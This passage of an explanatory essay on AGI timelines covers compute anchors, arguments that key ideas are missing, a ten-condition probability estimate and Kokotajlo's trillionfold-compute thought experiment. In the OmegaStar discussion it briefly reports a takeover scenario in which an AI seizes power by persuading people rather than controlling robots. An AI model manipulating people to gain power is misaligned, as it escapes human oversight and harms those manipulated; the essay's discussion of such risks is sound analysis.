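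The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but replaces the parameter count with the 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of information in human DNA. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes instead of specifying every connection in the brain. She doubted that researchers could do the same. If they could, she calculated that training a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person would cost about $2 million, compared with about $200 million for an ordinary network. Nobody had such a model in 2020, despite various attempts.

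| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight | Weight of this and all cheaper anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (hours to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon (months to years) | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
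| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% | 100% |

The weights are her judgements, and each median comes from a distribution that spans many orders of magnitude. She puts 35 per cent of the weight on anchors that require less computation than the medium-horizon one and 35 per cent on possibilities that require more, so the overall midpoint is close to the medium-horizon anchor's median, near 10^35 FLOP.

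To get a date, Cotra forecast how fast computation would become cheaper, how much more developers would spend on it, and how far better algorithms would reduce the requirement. Her median date for when somebody could afford to train transformative AI was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction. According to figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, algorithmic progress has been at least twice as fast.

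Her report's treatment of the long horizon offers the strongest support for someone who expects AGI to need far more computation. She called the long horizon a "naive default" because it extends existing methods to a brain-sized model and assumes that nobody finds a shortcut for teaching slow skills. She put 35 per cent on the requirement being at that level or higher, and could see how someone might put about two thirds on it being above that level. But she could not see how anyone would defend even odds that it exceeds the evolution anchor.

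### What could raise the cost

The 10^41 FLOP estimate covers only the brains. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected objections to the estimate and tried to work out how much each would change it. In one of these, the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that neurons respond to their environment, so a simulation of evolution must compute the environment too.

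The extra computation depends on how much simulated world each animal needs. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft can do about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and a supercomputer that simulated Earth's atmosphere could do 4 × 10^13. Running either machine for all 10^16 seconds adds less than 10^30 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10^41. But this assumes that all 10^21 animals share one world. If each animal needed its own Minecraft world, the worlds would take 50 million times as much computation as the brains, and the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

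A reasonable compromise is to divide the computing power by area. Spending 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second on the environment would add 40 per cent to the computation needed for the brains. Spread over Earth's surface, this gives each 10-metre square about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per second, more than enough to run Minecraft there. Cotra also replied in her report that models that learn from text, images or video need almost no computation for their environment, and that in video games the player and the game need roughly the same amount. She was less sure about rich simulated worlds.

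Much higher figures depend on simulating physics in fine detail. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose reached 10^60 FLOP by allowing one FLOP per second for every atom in 10^10 people, then multiplying by a million for other life and the environment. Shulman and Bostrom think a close copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. Programmers could design a simpler world that rewards abstract reasoning directly, and AI programs already learn in environments as simple as a board game. Simulating the environment could plausibly add several orders of magnitude to the computation needed, but there is little reason to expect it to add nineteen.

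A bigger worry is that engineers might build an environment and find that it rewards the wrong thing. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this the "hard paths hypothesis", which holds that few environments, even complex ones made up of many tasks, straightforwardly lead a learning system to general intelligence. General intelligence might be the best strategy in an environment, but a learning system might still not reach it because every small improvement leads towards some narrow skill.

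The history of AI gives this some support. People once expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and later had similar hopes for Go and StarCraft. Each time, training produced a system good at the game and nothing else. Ngo adds a thought experiment in which another species is given as many neurons as humans have, with no added weight or energy use, and its brain evolves for a hundred million years in its present body and surroundings. He expects most species would still not learn advanced mathematics. Many are too solitary to need language, or have no way to use complex tools. Our ancestors lived in large groups and had long childhoods, dexterous fingers and flexible voices, and perhaps all of these were needed together. We can't infer from our own success that the combination is common, because of the observation selection effect.

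If the hypothesis is true, the computation needed for one evolutionary run has to be multiplied by the number of environments engineers try before finding a good one. But language models have weakened the case for the hypothesis. Language was hard to evolve because speaking is of little use until somebody else can understand it. An AI that trains on human writing avoids this problem because the writing already exists and is full of human concepts. Soon after publishing the essay, Ngo agreed that GPT-3 had made the environment look less important than he had thought, but he still doubted that training on text alone would produce good reasoning. Developers have since added training on problems with checkable answers, and the resulting models reason far better than GPT-3 did. So for much of what people mean by general intelligence, engineers found at least one workable environment fairly easily.

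Third, the computation needed could be higher if Earth was lucky. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises the possibility that evolution produces general intelligence on only a few of the planets where it runs. If so, repeating it on one simulated planet would probably fail. Hanson's median estimate is one expanding civilisation for every 10^20 planets, so it may seem that the computation needed should rise by a factor of 10^20.

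The computation required would rise by much less, because making one run longer raises the chance of success more than spending the same computation on extra runs. In Carter's model with six hard steps, the chance of success grows as the sixth power of the time, so a run about 2,200 times as long is 10^20 times as likely to succeed. The computation required then rises by little more than three orders of magnitude, to about 2 × 10^44 FLOP. The researcher Ege Erdil, whose reasoning Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, put the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude. He also argued that it could be zero, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last ten million years, while hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. But the human brain could still have been the last hard step. Extra time also doesn't help if a planet gets only one chance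 at a step, or if the odds are as bad as in Hard Intelligence.

### What could lower it

Evolution was a very wasteful way to produce intelligence, since natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants. A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous place the animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of selection's power goes into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid all this by testing candidates directly for intelligence and gradually making the tests harder so that the search does not get stuck.

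According to the paper, this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". A reduction of 5 would lower the evolution anchor to 10^36 FLOP, which is still beyond any project now in prospect, while a reduction of 25 would lower it to 10^16, which the K computer could have done in a second. Cotra identified some of the same waste. For instance, wild populations are as large as their habitats allow, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. She still left the anchor at 10^41, partly to make up for computation she might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of early animals.

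The record of machine learning is better evidence that engineers need much less computation than evolution used. On the anchor's figures, evolution used 10^25 FLOP every second. Training GPT-4 therefore took as much computation as about two seconds of evolution, and the largest runs of 2026 took as much as a little over two minutes. If engineers were only as efficient as natural selection, these models should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons. A commenter on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* thinks this prediction is wrong enough to discard the anchor entirely. That goes too far if the anchor is only an upper limit. The models also learn from text that human brains produced, so they get some of the results of evolution without repeating the computation.

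The amount of computation that Earth's energy supply could have supported also limits the estimate. Erdil started from the 4 × 10^24 joules a year that Earth receives from the Sun, and from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. After allowing for Earth's temperature, the inefficiency of real physical systems and the energy used for things other than computation, he arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

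Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human. The average joule of sunlight surely produced less computation than a joule used by a person, so this should still give an upper bound. They report bounds of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's energy consumption and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the whole body's, with best guesses of roughly 10^37 to 10^38 FLOP.

These bounds do not follow from their stated inputs. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP per second it does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules, which at that efficiency gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, more than a million times the published bound. Either the calculation includes large unstated deductions or it contains an error. Such deductions are conceivable, since living things capture only a small part of the sunlight and nervous systems use only a small part of that.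 But Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as an unpolished draft, and it is weak evidence for a limit below 10^41. Even if the two bounds are correct, they lower the evolution anchor only by a factor of two to five.

### Whether evolution's cost limits engineers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, rejects the whole approach. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, he argues that AI advances through new kinds of algorithm, and that the algorithms behind transformative AI will look nothing like those of 2020. Knowing how much computation one method needs would then help very little in estimating how much another needs. Someone using the approach in the 1960s would have had to ask how much computation would turn ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple scripts, into GPT-3. The writer Scott Alexander compares this to a Victorian scientist predicting spaceships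 by plotting the growth of ocean liners until they are as big as the moon.

Yudkowsky would not be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually get AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thinks it might take a century or a millennium to get close. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) makes a milder claim, giving a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming computer of 2023 would be enough. It argues that 10^14 FLOP per second is more than enough to match the human brain.

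Both claims are about running a finished AGI, which can take far less computation than training one. A machine that ran at 10^14 FLOP per second and learned as efficiently as a person would need about 10^23 FLOP to reach an adult level of ability, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But the same essay notes that, relative to the computation needed to run them, language models need about ten million times as much training as brains do. Nobody knows how to close that gap, so the computation AGI needs depends heavily on whether somebody finds a much better way for machines to learn.

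The objection most weakens the anchors as estimates of how much computation AGI will need. It weakens the evolution anchor less as an upper limit, because a better route can only reduce that amount. The estimates can also be defended with Carl Shulman's argument that progress in AI software has depended mostly on hardware, and that researchers have found the best algorithms for a given amount of computation fairly soon after getting it. If so, new kinds of algorithm will keep arriving as computing power grows, and that growth remains a useful guide to when AGI will arrive.

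Yudkowsky's premise also doesn't by itself imply that AGI is close. He thinks new kinds of algorithm will bring it much sooner than the biological anchors report suggests. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed the report, also expects transformative AI to need something more efficient than deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's models. But she can imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking far longer than thirty years.

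## The case that essential ideas or conditions are still missing

Yudkowsky and Lin both expect AGI to need something better than today's neural-network methods, and several other researchers have said what they think those methods lack. Their opponents believe developers can reach AGI by giving existing methods more computation and data, with small improvements along the way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, calls this "arguably the central disagreement" in the field.

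### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun helped invent the kind of neural network that computers use to recognise images, and spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He now thinks the industry is on the wrong track. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he has raised about $1 billion for AMI, a company that plans to build "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

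Language models learn by predicting the next word in a text. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said this works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict than language. His remarks appear in IT之家's Chinese news report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

LeCun wants machines to learn to predict what will happen, including the effects of their own actions, without predicting every detail. For example, anyone can predict that a glass falling off a table will break, but nobody can give a probability to every picture that might come next, because each splinter could land in countless places. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. LeCun thinks a larger language model still would not learn to make predictions like the one about the glass, because text contains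 too little of the necessary information.

LeCun's main evidence is driving. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, in all conditions. He attributes this gap to the sixteen years the teenager has already spent moving about and watching other things move. He argues that a child learns more from watching the world than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

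The amount of visual data can't be what matters most, since children born blind also develop general intelligence. Watching may not be enough, either. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has a chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies. It argues that a system that only watches video typically learns which events go together, but not how to act. A system with a body can also learn what causes what by trying things and seeing what happens, although a body is not strictly necessary for this, according to the chapter. The chapter also finds no obstacle in principle to building human-level systems with bodies.

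If a world model is the only thing missing, AI before AGI will write software and prove theorems while people still do most physical work. This is roughly the situation in 2026, which fits LeCun's view. But it also fits the view that robots only need more training data, because the internet has far more text than data on handling physical objects.

### Learning from few examples and learning on the job

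François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, thinks the important gap is in learning something new from little data. He designed the ARC puzzles, now in their third version, ARC-AGI-3, to test whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule for itself. With enough training, a system can do well on every task that resembles its examples and still be poor at learning a different one. More training then adds familiar tasks without making the system a better learner.

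In 2024, Chollet said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He was criticizing the industry's concentration on language models. The remark predates the release of models that reason at length before answering, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks of current systems.

The psychologist Gary Marcus similarly argues that the industry uses massive amounts of data, much of it from human behaviour, as a substitute for intelligence. He has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The rule that x + 0 = x, for example, holds for every number, including numbers nobody has written down. A network trained only on examples may get familiar cases right but fail on unfamiliar ones, and adding more examples still leaves some cases out.

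Developers can supply part of what Marcus wants without replacing language models. A model can write a program and run it, or write a proof for a separate program to check. The AAAI report distinguishes formal reasoning, which comes with a guarantee of correctness, from the plausible reasoning of language models, which does not. A proof checker adds that guarantee to the proofs it accepts. Marcus can fairly count this as a step towards the hybrid he recommends, but it is a much smaller change than starting over with a new kind of AI.

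Learning on the job may be harder to add. The Decoder's account of the AAAI report lists continual learning, long-term planning and memory of specific events among the things current systems cannot do. Training sets a model's parameters, and using the model afterwards does not change them. An employee who has spent six months in a firm knows its customers, its habits and which colleagues to ask, but a language model, however large, begins each job with its original training and whatever notes somebody provides.

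Good notes can make up for some of this, and developers can retrain a model on what happened last month. But notes are better for facts than for skills. It is hard to learn the violin from a book, for example. If this were the main gap, AI before AGI would do almost any work that can be explained in a written briefing, while people kept the jobs that depend on long experience in one place.

These arguments all start from something that today's systems do badly. That weakness alone doesn't show that current methods can't be extended to overcome it, and the same inference has been wrong before. Ngo's doubts about reasoning, for instance, held only until developers added training on problems with checkable answers, which took more than scale but much less than a new theory of intelligence.

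### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The society's report also included a survey in which, according to the chapter on AGI, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Fortune (2025) treated this as support for LeCun, who had said that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. The survey question was broader, covering all current approaches.

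The survey had 475 respondents. About 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a company. About a fifth were students, and just over half came from North America. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent answered those on reasoning, 36 per cent those on AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter on hype, and 31 per cent those on embodied AI. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76 per cent comes from between 150 and 260 people, who may have had stronger views than the rest.

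The question's wording matters more than the sample. Someone who expected AGI within five years, with the help of one or two new training methods, could consistently have answered "very unlikely". The responses therefore show that many researchers expected to need new ideas, but not how large or how distant they thought those ideas were. Many seem to have had something substantial in mind, since about 62 per cent of those who answered on reasoning thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. All respondents answered by early 2025, so they had not seen the models of 2026.

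### Ten conditions for cheap AGI

Even with the right ideas, AGI might have little effect until other conditions are in place. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the estimated probabilities of ten such conditions. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 10 to 45 per cent. Both worked in AI, Sanders at OpenAI and Allyn-Feuer as a director of AI products at a drug company.

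They define "transformative AGI" strictly. It must do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour, including the cost of training and any robot bodies, and people must already be using it on a large scale by 2043. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
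| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
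| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Missing ideas account for little of the pessimism. Even if the first two conditions were certain, the estimate would be only 1.7 per cent. The three conditions about running costs, robots and production lower it the most, with a joint probability of about 4 per cent.

The second condition is fast feedback. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could play 44 million games in nine hours because a computer can play and score a game almost instantly. A self-driving car has to learn on real roads, so companies have spent years and billions of dollars collecting driving experience. Many human skills take years to learn, and an AI that had to learn them at the same pace would not be ready by 2043.

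The third condition depends on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate that the brain's computing power is 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, far above the 10^15 Cotra used. An H100 chip can do about 2 × 10^15. The 27 million chips in Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project could therefore run between 54 and 540 artificial workers on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, or 54 million on Cotra's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do allow for AGI needing much less computation than a brain, giving an 80 per cent chance that the two are within four orders of magnitude of each other. But the 16 per cent follows largely from where they centred that range, and someone who started from Cotra's figure would have little reason to accept it.

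An obvious objection is that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number, as the paper acknowledges. If each condition really had a 90 per cent chance, all ten would hold 35 per cent of the time, but a cautious forecaster who put each at 80 per cent would get 11 per cent. Small errors in the same direction compound, and people wary of sounding overconfident tend to make such errors.

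The conditions also depend on one another. Multiplying their probabilities is still valid if each one takes account of the earlier successes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs do, and that in a world on track for AGI they expect much faster growth in factories than otherwise, but also more regulation and a greater risk of war. They may still have underestimated how much AGI could help meet the other conditions. If the missing algorithm learned quickly, ran cheaply, controlled robots well and needed few new chips, the second to fifth conditions would follow from the first, and the total would rise from 0.4 to 23 per cent.

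Some routes may also avoid a condition altogether. An AI that needed ten years to learn a trade would have to do so only once, because its owners could then copy it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept the conditions general enough to cover different routes. This is fair for the condition on algorithms but less convincing for the one on fast learning, which copying could plausibly make unnecessary.

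AI reasoning has improved since 2023, which is a reason to raise the first probability, but even certainty there would raise the total only to 0.7 per cent. Algorithmic progress matters more because it affects the third condition. The paper estimated that computer hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and would gain at most two in fifteen years. If algorithms keep becoming two to six times more efficient each year, the range given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they would supply the other three in four to ten years. However, those gains are in training, and the cost of running an AGI that nobody has designed might not fall as fast.

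The paper used driving as one of its main examples of slow progress, listing 31 predictions of self-driving cars made since 1940, of which 27 had already proved too optimistic. Waymo has since published data in which its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. This weakens the example but doesn't overturn it, because Waymo chooses where its cars operate. The paper's five conditions about derailment have changed least. If those risks were spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first three and a half would raise the chance of avoiding them all from 38 to about 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect most of the danger to come when AGI is close, so on their view 45 per cent is too high.

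AGI in the ordinary sense, which sets no limit on cost, could still arrive fairly soon under their forecast. They say that before 2043, AGIs as intelligent as people might advise governments, write best-selling books and join space missions, but still not meet their definition because the systems would cost too much to run. Warehouses might operate with almost no staff. The period before transformative AGI would then be long and would bring extraordinary technology, some of it developed by AGI.

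### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to make brain-like AI safe, agrees with LeCun that language models are the wrong kind of system, but he expects the right kind to need very little computation. In *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. He thinks language models do without it by using enormous amounts of computation and engineering work.

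His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, which Byrnes thinks all run one general learning method. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people have used the same brain design, unmodified, to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does.

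This is good evidence that a better learning method exists, but weaker evidence that the method is simple, because the genome's 750 million bytes leave room for a great deal of built-in structure, even though much of it concerns the rest of the body. Even much simpler brains have been hard to copy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point to a worm with only 302 neurons, whose connections scientists have mapped completely. In 2023, after a decade of work, a project to simulate the worm still could not make the simulated version crawl or eat. Byrnes wants to understand how brains learn and does not propose to copy one neuron by neuron, but the worm shows how little a wiring diagram can explain.

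Byrnes expects that one gaming graphics chip could both train and run an AGI at human speed, and that developers will shorten training to a couple of weeks by using many chips in parallel. Based on the figures given earlier for his view, 10^14 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, that would take about 800 chips. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to build AGI.

He expects the remaining research to be equally modest. Once the new method does anything that looks relevant to AGI, he thinks it will take 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The transition might take two years or happen within a single training run. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to build up its own understanding,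 as AlphaZero did with chess. It would be unimpressive for most of that process, but nothing in particular would stop its improvement at human level.

AlphaZero is an unusually favorable comparison, because chess gives instant and perfect feedback. Learning in two weeks what a person learns in their first twenty years means learning about 500 times as fast. A computer can read or run simulations at that speed, but it can't make a plant grow or a customer reply 500 times faster. If AGI needs much real-world experience, the slow feedback that worried Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would slow Byrnes's system too.

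Critics also ask why nobody has found the idea already, given how much it would be worth. Byrnes concedes that valuable breakthroughs seldom go undiscovered for long, but he mentions exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also compares the missing idea to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had not proved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Existing AI might find the idea before people do, but Byrnes doubts it, because he thinks language models will only ever be useful research tools. The 2026 review of AGI forecasts describes a similar position, that current systems may be unable even to invent the architecture that would succeed them. But if Byrnes is right that the new method needs little computation, AI systems could test a great many candidates.

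His argument depends on the claim that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He states this as a belief and does not defend it in the essay, though he expects events to show quite soon whether it is true.

LeCun's view and the ten-condition argument both allow for years of impressive technology before AGI, but Byrnes's view does not require them. He expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's, with better chips and more widespread language models, perhaps before its developers have released any product based on it. If he is right, a world without nanofactories or other dramatic inventions could be two years from AGI, and nobody could tell by looking at its largest computers.

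The missing idea could also take decades to find. Byrnes guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. At their recent rate of growth, training runs would reach the 10^35 FLOP of Kokotajlo's thought experiment near the middle of that range. If the idea came late in the range, people might already have had years to use that much computing power for other things, and there would be enough hardware to run an immense number of copies of an AI that needs only one gaming chip.

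## The case that a trillionfold more computation would be enough

Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* uses a thought experiment to argue that more computation can make up for the ideas AI lacks, which LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes all doubt. In 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster, and improves memory and the links between chips to match. Researchers have until the end of 2020 to use these machines, with only the ideas they really had in those years. DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP on AlphaStar, and OpenAI used about the same on GPT-3, so in this world their largest projects can use 10^35. An ordinary academic project can use 10^32, which is about 77,000 times Nesov's estimate for the largest training runs of 2026.

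Kokotajlo puts the chance that somebody in this imagined world builds transformative AI by the end of 2020 at 90 per cent. His own reasoning pointed to 99 per cent, but he lowered it to allow for unknown problems and for the people who disagree with him. He does not expect anyone to own such computers soon. He uses the story to ask whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough to train transformative AI with the ideas of 2020.

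### Why the answer changes the date

Cotra's model estimates how likely transformative AI is to arrive by a given date, based on her probabilities for how much computation it might need. Her median is near 10^35 FLOP, which amounts to a 50 per cent answer to Kokotajlo's question of whether a trillionfold more computation would be enough.

Someone might accept the rest of the model but answer 80 per cent. The simplest adjustment is then to multiply every probability below 10^35 FLOP by 1.6 (80 divided by 50) and shrink those above it. Cotra's model gave a 30 per cent chance of transformative AI by a little after 2040. Multiplying by 1.6 raises this to 48 per cent, so the median moves from a little after 2050 to a little after 2040. Few other changes to the model matter as much. Kokotajlo found that Cotra's median would move only to about 2045 even if computation kept getting cheaper at its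 historical rate, which she doubted.

In *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Shimi, Collman and Perret (2021) found his projects worrying but questioned this step. A project that needs a trillion times more computation seems to give no reason to expect success with a million times more. Similarly, explaining how to build something for a trillion dollars does not show that it might be built for a million.

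Kokotajlo replied with an analogy. You hear that a bridge is being built near your town, and have no idea whether it will take a hundred tons of steel or a billion. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. This rules out the largest figures, but you have no reason to shift all their probability to the largest ones that remain, so a few hundred tons also becomes more likely.

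In the discussion under the review, a critic used two coins to show that this reasoning can fail. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. If you then see that the second coin landed heads, a 3 is impossible, but the chance of a 1 is still 50 per cent because it depends only on the first coin. Only the chance of a 2 rises, to 50 per cent. Similarly, success at AI with a thousand times more computation might take some surprising effect that nobody has thought of. Learning that brute force works with a trillion times more would then barely change the chance of that effect.

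The ten-year shift is therefore closer to an upper estimate. If all the extra probability goes to amounts between Cotra's 30 per cent mark and 10^35 FLOP, the median moves by roughly six years. Kokotajlo has a fair answer to more extreme versions, which put nearly all the extra probability just below 10^35. He argues that anyone who thinks AI is far more likely to need 10^34 FLOP than 10^36 is claiming to know a lot about a number nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

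### Four projects that aim at general intelligence

Kokotajlo sketched five projects for the imaginary world. Four of them aim at something like AGI, while Skunkworks would automate engineering.

| Project | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a brain-sized network on 30,000 video games | 10^30 FLOP per game |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a huge language model, then evolve organisations made of its copies | 6 × 10^34 FLOP for training alone |
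| Crystal Nights | Evolve minds in a simulated world | 10^41 FLOP without shortcuts |
| Neuromorph | Search through simulated brains for one that learns | 10^25 FLOP per brain for each simulated year |
| Skunkworks | Generate engineering designs and test them in simulation | A million times more computation per test, and a million tests per design |

**OmegaStar** is an enlarged AlphaStar. AlphaStar had about 10^8 parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses. OmegaStar has ten million times more, about the size of a human brain. Training AlphaStar on StarCraft took 10^23 FLOP, so giving OmegaStar as much practice at one game takes 10^23 × 10^7 = 10^30 FLOP. The online store Steam had about 30,000 games, and practising all of them takes 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or a third of the computing budget (Kokotajlo rounds this to a tenth). The rest is used for predicting text, images and video, and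 for conversations with billions of people. Learning so many games might give the network general skills instead of 30,000 separate ones.

A commenter on the review thought this budget was far too small for an AI that could seize power, because a StarCraft match takes thousands of actions while winning a war takes billions, in a much more complicated world. Kokotajlo answered that much of the planning ability learned in shorter games would carry over. He also thought that an AI could gain power as politicians and chief executives do, by persuading people, without needing to control robots. The commenter considered this second point the stronger reason to expect the danger sooner, and Kokotajlo tentatively agreed.

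**Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model that has 10^17 parameters and learns from 10^17 pieces of text, audio and video. Both numbers are nearly a million times larger than GPT-3's. At six FLOP per parameter per piece, training takes 6 × 10^34 FLOP, although the essay gives 10^34. According to trends known in 2020, a model with only ten thousand times GPT-3's parameters and training time would already be close to the best possible at predicting text.

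People then write a library of small programs that call the model. One program breaks a vague question into precise ones. Another checks facts by listing the claims in each paragraph of an article, searching the web for each claim and comparing the results. A program that writes articles can call the fact-checker, and larger programs can call the article writer, so that many calls to the model work together like the departments of a bureaucracy. Companies now sell AI agents that work roughly like this on a far smaller scale.

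Finally, the project evolves these bureaucracies by running 50,000 of them for 100 million calls each, copying the best with changes, and repeating this for 50,000 generations. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so the search takes 5 × 10^34 FLOP if every call produces one token. But a useful call produces far more, and at 1,000 tokens per call, the search would take 500 times the whole budget. The computation left after training would be enough for only about 1,400 bureaucracies over 1,400 generations.

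**Crystal Nights**, named after a science fiction story, repeats evolution in a simulated world. The evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP and the project has 10^35, so it must be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo lists ways to achieve this:

- Start with large-brained land animals instead of worms.
- Make big brains cost no extra energy, and remove the limit that the skull places on their size.
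- Let animals come back to life several times, or pass what they have learned directly to their offspring.
- Raise the mutation rate, and stop wasteful contests such as the one for larger antlers.
- Scatter machines around the world that give out food to any animal that solves a puzzle.

He compares the result to dog breeding, which changed wolves much faster than natural selection would have.

A millionfold saving is within the range that Shulman and Bostrom considered possible, and a rough calculation makes it look more plausible. On Cotra's figures, a human brain does 10^15 FLOP per second. With 10^35 FLOP, the project could run a million animals with brains a hundredth as powerful for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That leaves no computation for simulating their world, and a million animals is a small population compared with those in nature. But breeders have changed dogs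 a great deal with far fewer animals and in far less time. The project would still fail if evolution reached human intelligence through a step as improbable as those in Hard Intelligence.

**Neuromorph** uses the Hodgkin–Huxley model, at 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so simulating one takes about 10^17 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a simulated year. Kokotajlo rounds this up to 10^25. Researchers scan a brain as well as they can, fill in the missing details at random within biologically plausible limits, and let the result run for a year to see whether it learns anything. The first attempts will probably produce gibberish. The researchers then adjust the details and try again, with 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations:

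10^5 × 10^5 × 10^25 FLOP = 10^35 FLOP

This calculation ignores synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) uses a more detailed model and gets 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second for a human brain, 98 per cent of it for synapses. At that rate the budget covers about 15,000 brains over 15,000 generations, which is still a very large search.

One commenter asked Kokotajlo why, in that case, nobody had done the same for the roundworm *C. elegans*. It has 302 neurons, and simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost about three dollars. Kokotajlo replied that a worm's genes can specify each neuron individually, whereas human genes can give only general instructions for billions of neurons, so a worm may be harder to simulate per neuron. He added that Neuromorph only has to produce something that works and need not copy anyone.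 The commenter expected the project to run into many unspecified details and thought searching through all the combinations would quickly use up the budget. Kokotajlo considered Neuromorph the least promising of the five. He said the exchange had lowered his estimate of its chances, but he still put them above even.

### Automated engineering without general intelligence

Skunkworks is different because no part of it has to think. It follows the example of a search program that designed a pair of antennas for a NASA spacecraft in the 2000s. The program generated designs, simulated each one, kept the best and varied them. Two evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency and took about three person-months of work, compared with 38 per cent and five person-months for a contractor's conventional antennas.

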